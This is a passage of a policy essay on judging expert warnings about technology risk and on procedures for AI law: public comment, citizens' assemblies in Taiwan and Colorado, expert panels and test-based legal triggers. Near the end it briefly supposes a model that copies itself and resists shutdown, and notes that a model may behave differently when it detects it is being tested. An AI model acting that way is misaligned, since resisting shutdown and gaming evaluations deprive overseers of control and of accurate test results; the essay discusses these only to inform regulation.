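Goldman suspects that a track record may be the best evidence of expertise, because a layperson can often check a prediction afterwards even if she could not have made it. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether a solar eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomer was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't.

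Both sides of the AI debate have made predictions that failed. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. On a podcast in 2022, LeCun argued that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Little more than a year later, chatbots were correctly answering questions about this.

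Records like these are good evidence about who understands AI's abilities, but the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament could not use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on the risk of catastrophe to believe. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence for the sceptics. If the true risk were 1% a year, someone who predicted each year that nothing would happen would still have about a 90% chance of a perfect record after ten years.

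### Warnings that came true

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the warning for years, and the chairman of DuPont reportedly called it science fiction. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to phase the gases out. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. The warning did well on Goldman's tests fairly early, because Molina and Rowland published a mechanism that other chemists could check, and separate teams later confirmed it with measurements.

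The warning about leaded petrol took much longer to prevail. In the 1920s the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead from car exhausts would poison people so gradually that the fuel would be in use almost everywhere before anyone noticed. For about forty years most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the lead industry who considered the fuel safe. A legislator who counted expert opinions in 1950 would have found broad agreement with Kehoe, but very little of it was independent. The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) lists leaded petrol among "widely accepted tragedies".

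### Alarms that proved false

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, and new varieties of wheat and rice fed many more. Ehrlich was a professor at Stanford, but he studied butterflies, and his forecast depended on how quickly farmers could raise their yields. The wider fear of overpopulation also did harm. In India, for example, the government sterilised more than six million people in 1976, many of them under pressure.

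In January of the same year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. Hansen and Tickner describe what followed in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the full version of the European Environment Agency's report. According to one theory, major flu epidemics came every eleven years, so one seemed due in 1977. According to another, dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years. President Ford called in the country's leading experts, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," Ford said.

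The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials stopped the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It had struck roughly one in 100,000–200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

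The swine flu warning came from qualified experts who agreed with one another. But they relied on the same small outbreak and the same theories about flu cycles, so their unanimous vote was weaker evidence than it seemed. Several of them also thought Ford had made up his mind before they met. British researchers had exposed six volunteers to the virus, and four developed minor symptoms and none became sicker than that. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

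In 1976 the majority of experts raised a false alarm and the few dissenters were right. The case is therefore a reason to listen to minorities, although some people cite it as a reason to ignore them.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's two reports mostly describe cases in which governments ignored warnings and harm followed. For the first report, in 2001, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner later looked for such examples. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms in books and lists such as the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, and judged that only four really were false alarms.

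| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, ozone depletion, Love Canal |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution created a new risk | 6 | Alar, nitrites in meat |
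| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease |

People who agree on what happened can still disagree about whether an alarm was false. Kuran and Sunstein used Love Canal and Alar to show how alarm can spread without good evidence, but Hansen and Tickner classify Love Canal as a real risk and Alar as a trade-off between risks.

The figure of four depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner count one only if a government regulated the supposed danger and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger did not exist. The Scientific Alliance, writing on the Cambridge Network's website, objects that this leaves out scares that do harm without any regulation. Its best example is the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents not to vaccinate their children. The objection is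 sound, although the Alliance wrongly says that Hansen and Tickner consider the MMR question undecided.

Leaving out the 32 undecided cases raises the share of false alarms from 5% to 7%. Also counting the alarms that led to no regulation as false raises it to 27%, but that is too high because some of those dangers were real. For example, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device on the list, injured many women.

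Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion, since they also suggest that needless rules may be rare because regulators have tried so hard to avoid them. A government that acted on weaker evidence would presumably make needless rules more often.

### Why such lists give no rate

The sociologist Allan Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, arrived at a very different figure. He reviewed 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, collected by an earlier researcher, and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13, or 42%, false alarms. Mazur started from warnings that had caused a controversy, while Hansen and Tickner started from complaints about warnings, so neither figure is the share of all warnings that prove false. They also disagree about particular cases. Hansen and Tickner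 cite Mazur as calling the scare over mercury in fish a false alarm, but they class it as a real risk.

No one has a complete record of past warnings, and most of the mistaken ones are soon forgotten. Suppose experts issue 1,000 minority warnings and 50 prove right. If historians remember 40 of those 50 but only 20 of the 950 failures, two-thirds of the warnings in the history books will have come true, although the real rate was 5%. An author who collects failed prophecies will get the opposite impression from the same warnings.

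A successful warning can also look like a false one. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on fixing software that could not handle dates after 1999. Few systems failed, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or wasted money. Many of the famous warnings did not come from a minority of experts, and almost all were about a chemical, a drug or a disease. Lawmakers could therefore learn little about superintelligence even from a reliable success rate for such warnings.

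Lists of past warnings may be more useful for showing which kinds tend to prove correct. According to a review in the magazine Resources, Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* found that, among 31 cases, alarms that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often valid than those that came from a government official or a citizens' group. Alarms that appeared on their own were also more often valid than those that appeared when the news was already full of other scares, perhaps because frightened people repeat one another. The amount of press coverage made no difference. Thirty-one cases are too few to establish a rule, and Rachel Carson's warning about DDT, which she wrote as a journalist, is a famous exception. But the pattern gives lawmakers some reason to take METR's reviews more seriously than an open letter, and to discount a warning that appears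 only after a month of alarming headlines.

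## How can evidence and broad deliberation enter AI law in practice?

Critics of the advocates' influence want AI law to be based on evidence and broad deliberation instead, but they seldom say who should gather the evidence or which citizens should deliberate. Governments already have procedures for both, and some have tried them on AI.

### Public comment on federal rules

Congress often passes a broad statute and leaves a federal agency to write the detailed rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before it issues the final rule. Agencies also collect comments through requests for information, often before they have drafted anything.

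Few people respond when governments invite public comment on AI policy. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US federal agency, asked for comments on AI models that anyone may download and received 326, about one for every million Americans. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared this with consultations in Australia, which drew 510 submissions, and Colombia, which drew 73, more than half of them from academics. None of the three governments advertised its consultation widely, and officials did not seem responsive to the comments.

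In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the evidence in 2,664 such comments. They were looking for signs of information capture, in which companies gain control of a regulator's decisions by supplying large amounts of complex technical material. The comments came from 40 dockets, the files that agencies keep on each proposed rule or request. The researchers used a language model to extract every hyperlink, footnote and reference, and checked its output against about a hundred comments they had annotated by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 at finding citations, where 1 is perfect. They then sorted the sources by type and compared groups of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

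| Commenter | Citations of all kinds, compared with a business | Citations of research articles, compared with a business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many | About 8 times |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | About the same |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. More than half of the 779 commenters in one part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all the self-citations. This small group was mixed, with 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

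Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. But counting citations could miss some capture, because a company that describes its own unpublished test results gives an agency technical information that nobody else has, without citing anything. They also couldn't measure what regulators did with the evidence. Earlier research they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, and that about two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Companies can also lobby officials and testify to Congress.

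The study provides even less information about how broad the participation was. Of 13,698 comments collected, Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 because they were under two pages long, and at least 8,327 of those came from individuals. Excluding them makes sense in a study of citations, because short comments rarely have any. But one form letter came from people in the animation and entertainment business who said AI companies had taken their work without consent and were competing with them. A letter like that is evidence of a harm even if it has no citations. A regulator who valued comments only for their citations would give weight mainly to organisations with research staff.

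### Advocates and honest brokers

The study takes its title from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who distinguished several roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow a lawmaker's choices in favour of one policy. An honest broker sets out a wider range of policies, with the evidence on each, and leaves the choice to the lawmaker. If a senator asked what to do about dangerous models, an advocate might make the case for licensing. A broker would describe licensing, audits, liability and leaving the law unchanged, and say what each would probably cost and what harm it would probably prevent.

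Pielke objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts present a political preference as though science required it, but not to open advocacy. This is a better complaint than the one about small groups because it concerns what people do rather than how many they are. It applies equally to a safety researcher who says science requires a pause and to a think tank that calls every safety rule unscientific.

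Tran and colleagues class civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite few. This inference is doubtful, as they partly concede, because their data do not record which policies a comment supports. Someone can cite many sources and still argue for only one side, as lawyers do in their briefs. It is also hard for one person to present every option fairly, so Pielke thought committees with varied members were better suited to doing so.

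### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Gold reports that voters in both parties want the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. But polls give only broad indications of which rules people would accept, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. One alternative is to choose citizens by lot and give them time to study the question. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual method, in which organisers hold a lottery among people who have agreed to take part. In a citizens' assembly, members typically meet over several weeks or months and agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll is shorter and surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they study and discuss a question.

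Taiwan held a deliberative poll on AI on 23 March 2024. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, received 1,760 valid replies and chose participants to match the population by age, sex and region. The 447 participants met online in 44 small groups, read balanced briefing material and questioned experts. They discussed how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information, and whether to rely on the platforms or the government to keep order. The results below come from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, in *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*.

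| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a good effect on daily life | 67.2% | 76.5% |
| AI has a bad effect on daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% |
| Government should fine platforms heavily for harmful misuse of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they are fixed | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

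After the discussions, people saw both more good and more harm in AI, and supported most of the rules slightly less. Support for disclosing algorithms fell sharply, which is the kind of change deliberation should produce if people hear a serious objection for the first time. But the ministry reports no control group that skipped the discussions, so some of these changes may have had other causes. After the discussions, 85% said platforms should bear the main responsibility for honest information, and 86% said the government should. At least seven in ten therefore agreed with both, which gives a legislator little help in choosing between them.

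The sample was not very representative either. Fewer than one in a hundred messages produced a valid reply, and 88% of participants had at least a college education.

### Did the Taiwanese assembly change the law?

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says that more than 85% of the participants were happy with a package of measures, that "it became law", and that official figures later showed a fall of over 94% in investment scams using deepfakes. The dates are consistent with Tang's account of how the measures became law. The Cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill on 9 May, and the legislature passed it on 12 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Anti-fraud act clears legislative floor* (2024). The act bans fraudulent advertisements and requires platforms to remove them, with fines of up to NT$100 million (about $3 million).

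However, Taipei Times (2024) attributed the bill's quick passage to a high level of consensus and noted how dissatisfied people were with fraud, so the bill might have passed without the assembly. None of the survey questions the ministry reports was about scam advertisements, though participants strongly supported labels on AI-generated content, and the draft act required such a label on advertisements with deepfakes. In *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*, the ministry had promised only that the participants' views would be "important references". The assembly may well have helped shape the rule on deepfakes, but it is poor evidence that deliberation can settle a dispute between powerful groups.

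In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, and businesses and consumer advocates fought over it for two years. A first task force split into public-interest and industry camps that agreed on little, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing*. In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the law's proposals with 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. It compared the participants with control groups that did not deliberate (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The Colorado sample has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it could give legislators only a rough idea of local opinion.

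Governor Jared Polis brought together business, education and consumer-rights advocates to revise Colorado's AI law, and they agreed on a plan after five months, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Federal pressure and a lawsuit also influenced the talks, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The plan became the basis for a narrower law, which replaced the original before the state had enforced it, so nobody learned how well the original worked. Bargaining between organised groups ended the stalemate, but it was not the broad deliberation that critics of small-group influence ask for.

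### Who writes the briefing, and who has to listen

Whoever chooses the briefing material can influence the result. In a questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that some AI programs had broken regulations without being instructed to, given wrong information, made flawed decisions and treated groups unfairly. It also cited studies of AI's economic potential. Even if every item is accurate, people who read about failures first might answer differently from people who read about medical uses first.

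The question participants are asked matters as much. In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. Its partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, and civil society groups and academics checked the briefing for balance. Participants said they would accept agents in riskier areas such as medicine and finance if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve each action (*People Shaping AI*). That is useful advice about how to build agents, but it would be a mistake to cite it as public consent to building them or as an answer to whether the law should restrict them.

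One remedy is to have opponents write the material together. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* describes a poll that the institute, which supports regulation, ran with an economist who opposed the bill. The question included both sides' arguments, among them the charge that the bill would hurt open source AI and concentrate power. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to 1. A deliberative poll could use the same method, with LeCun's allies and Yudkowsky's each approving the half of the briefing that presents their case, so that neither side could easily dismiss the result. The advocates also can't count on more information making people more afraid. In a controlled experiment summarised by Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, people who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of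 it.

Governments can also ignore what citizens recommend. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members graded his government's response 3.3 out of 10. In Ireland, by contrast, a citizens' assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum. Since 2017 Mongolia has required a national deliberative poll before parliament amends the constitution.

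A weaker duty would suit AI law better, since 450 people chosen by lot have no more right than a think tank to bind elected legislators. The British government must respond to parliamentary committee reports within two months, including the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Congress could give a citizens' assembly the same right to a written reply. Legislators could reject its advice, but they would have to explain why.

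The political scientist Hélène Landemore wants to go much further. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), written with Tang, she proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, on how fast AI should advance. The essay compares the race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, and one who expects the others to leave will settle for a hare. On this view, companies and countries would prefer a safe shared pace but race because they don't trust their rivals. Independent inspection would help them trust one another, and the assembly would serve as a witness they all found credible. It would also give people outside the United States a voice. But if a government would rather lead than share a slower pace, as some officials in Washington seem to, the problem is no longer a stag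 hunt, and trust alone won't solve it.

### Expert panels

Citizens can say which risks they would accept, but they need experts to tell them what the risks are. In a 2023 Time article, Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera called for an effort to map every potential risk from AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Two bodies now do something similar.

The British government chose Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report. About thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the independent writers had the final say over the content. This protects the report from government editing, unlike the IPCC's summaries, which governments approve line by line. It also gives much influence to Bengio, who is among the best-known people warning about catastrophe. The report deals with this by describing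 disagreements among experts. The 2025 edition, for instance, said that some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. It did not say how many experts held each view, or who they were.

The United Nations panel has stricter rules on membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 with 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. These rules would stop any one laboratory, foundation or country from filling the panel. The United States still voted against the appointments in February 2026. Under the founding resolution, the panel's reports should inform policy without prescribing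 it, a role much like that of Pielke's honest broker. The resolution covers membership in far more detail than how members should record dissent.

Both bodies could publish signed dissenting opinions, as courts do. If a sceptic on the panel signed a two-page dissent on loss of control, a legislator could check that person's reasons, interests and record, and see whether the majority had an answer.

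### Rules that adjust to evidence

Legislators can also write a law that changes as evidence arrives, for example by tying duties to test results, which eases the choice between acting too early and too late. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and the precautions they take when a test shows that it could. Developers set these thresholds themselves and may change them if they publish their reasons within 30 days. The European Union's AI Act gives companies less discretion. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must test it and reduce the risk. The European Commission can also apply those duties to a smaller model after an alert from a panel of independent experts.

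Triggers like these are attractive because people who disagree about the danger can accept the same rule. Suppose a law ordered a three-month halt, costing $20 billion, if independent testers found that a model could copy itself and resist shutdown. A sceptic who puts the chance of that finding at 2% expects the rule to cost $400 million, while someone who puts it at 50% sees a substantial chance that the halt will be needed. They need to agree only on what should follow a particular test result, not on the risk of extinction, which participants in the forecasting tournament still disputed after four months of argument. The rule is only as reliable as the test, however. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a developer that runs its own tests has a reason to make them less thorough.

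Incident reports are less prone to this problem because they concern what has already happened. Developers covered by SB 53 send theirs to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the law covers some systems before the public can use them. A sceptic should welcome incident reports too, since several years without a serious incident would be good evidence for relaxing the rules.

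A law can require officials to review that evidence on a set schedule. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. This could keep the law's computing threshold current, but the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature may not act on them.

An expiry clause forces a decision, because the law lapses unless legislators renew it. Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire in 2005. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006, while a power to collect business records lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to renew it. With an expiry clause, supporters must win a vote to keep a law, so opponents can end it by blocking renewal instead of having to pass a repeal. This doesn't reliably remove bad laws or protect good ones. Safety advocates might reasonably accept an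 expiry clause in a disclosure law if the preemption of state laws expired on the same date. The draft Great American AI Act would have ended its suspension of state laws after three years.

### Where speed defeats them

Incident reports with a review date come closest to satisfying both sides, because either side can use them to show that a rule is failing, whether sceptics think it useless or worried people think it too weak. Triggers could also satisfy many people if both sides helped to choose the tests. None of these measures would satisfy someone who wants superintelligence banned now, or someone who opposes any new duty on AI companies.

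All of these procedures are slow compared with AI development. Colorado took two years to replace a law it had never enforced. Even in Taiwan, where the bill was popular, almost four months passed between the assembly and the statute. The International AI Safety Report appears once a year, and in October 2025 it began adding shorter updates because a yearly report could not keep up. A model might be trained, used inside a company and superseded between two yearly editions.

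Deliberation is of little use once an emergency has begun. If AI agents are attacking a hospital's computers, officials can't convene a random sample of citizens to ask whether to cut the agents off, but people can discuss that question beforehand. A citizens' assembly could spend three months considering what finding should stop a model's release, who should have the power to stop it, and for how long, with experts from both sides explaining the tests. Congress could then write the assembly's answers into a legal trigger that works within hours, and review it every year.
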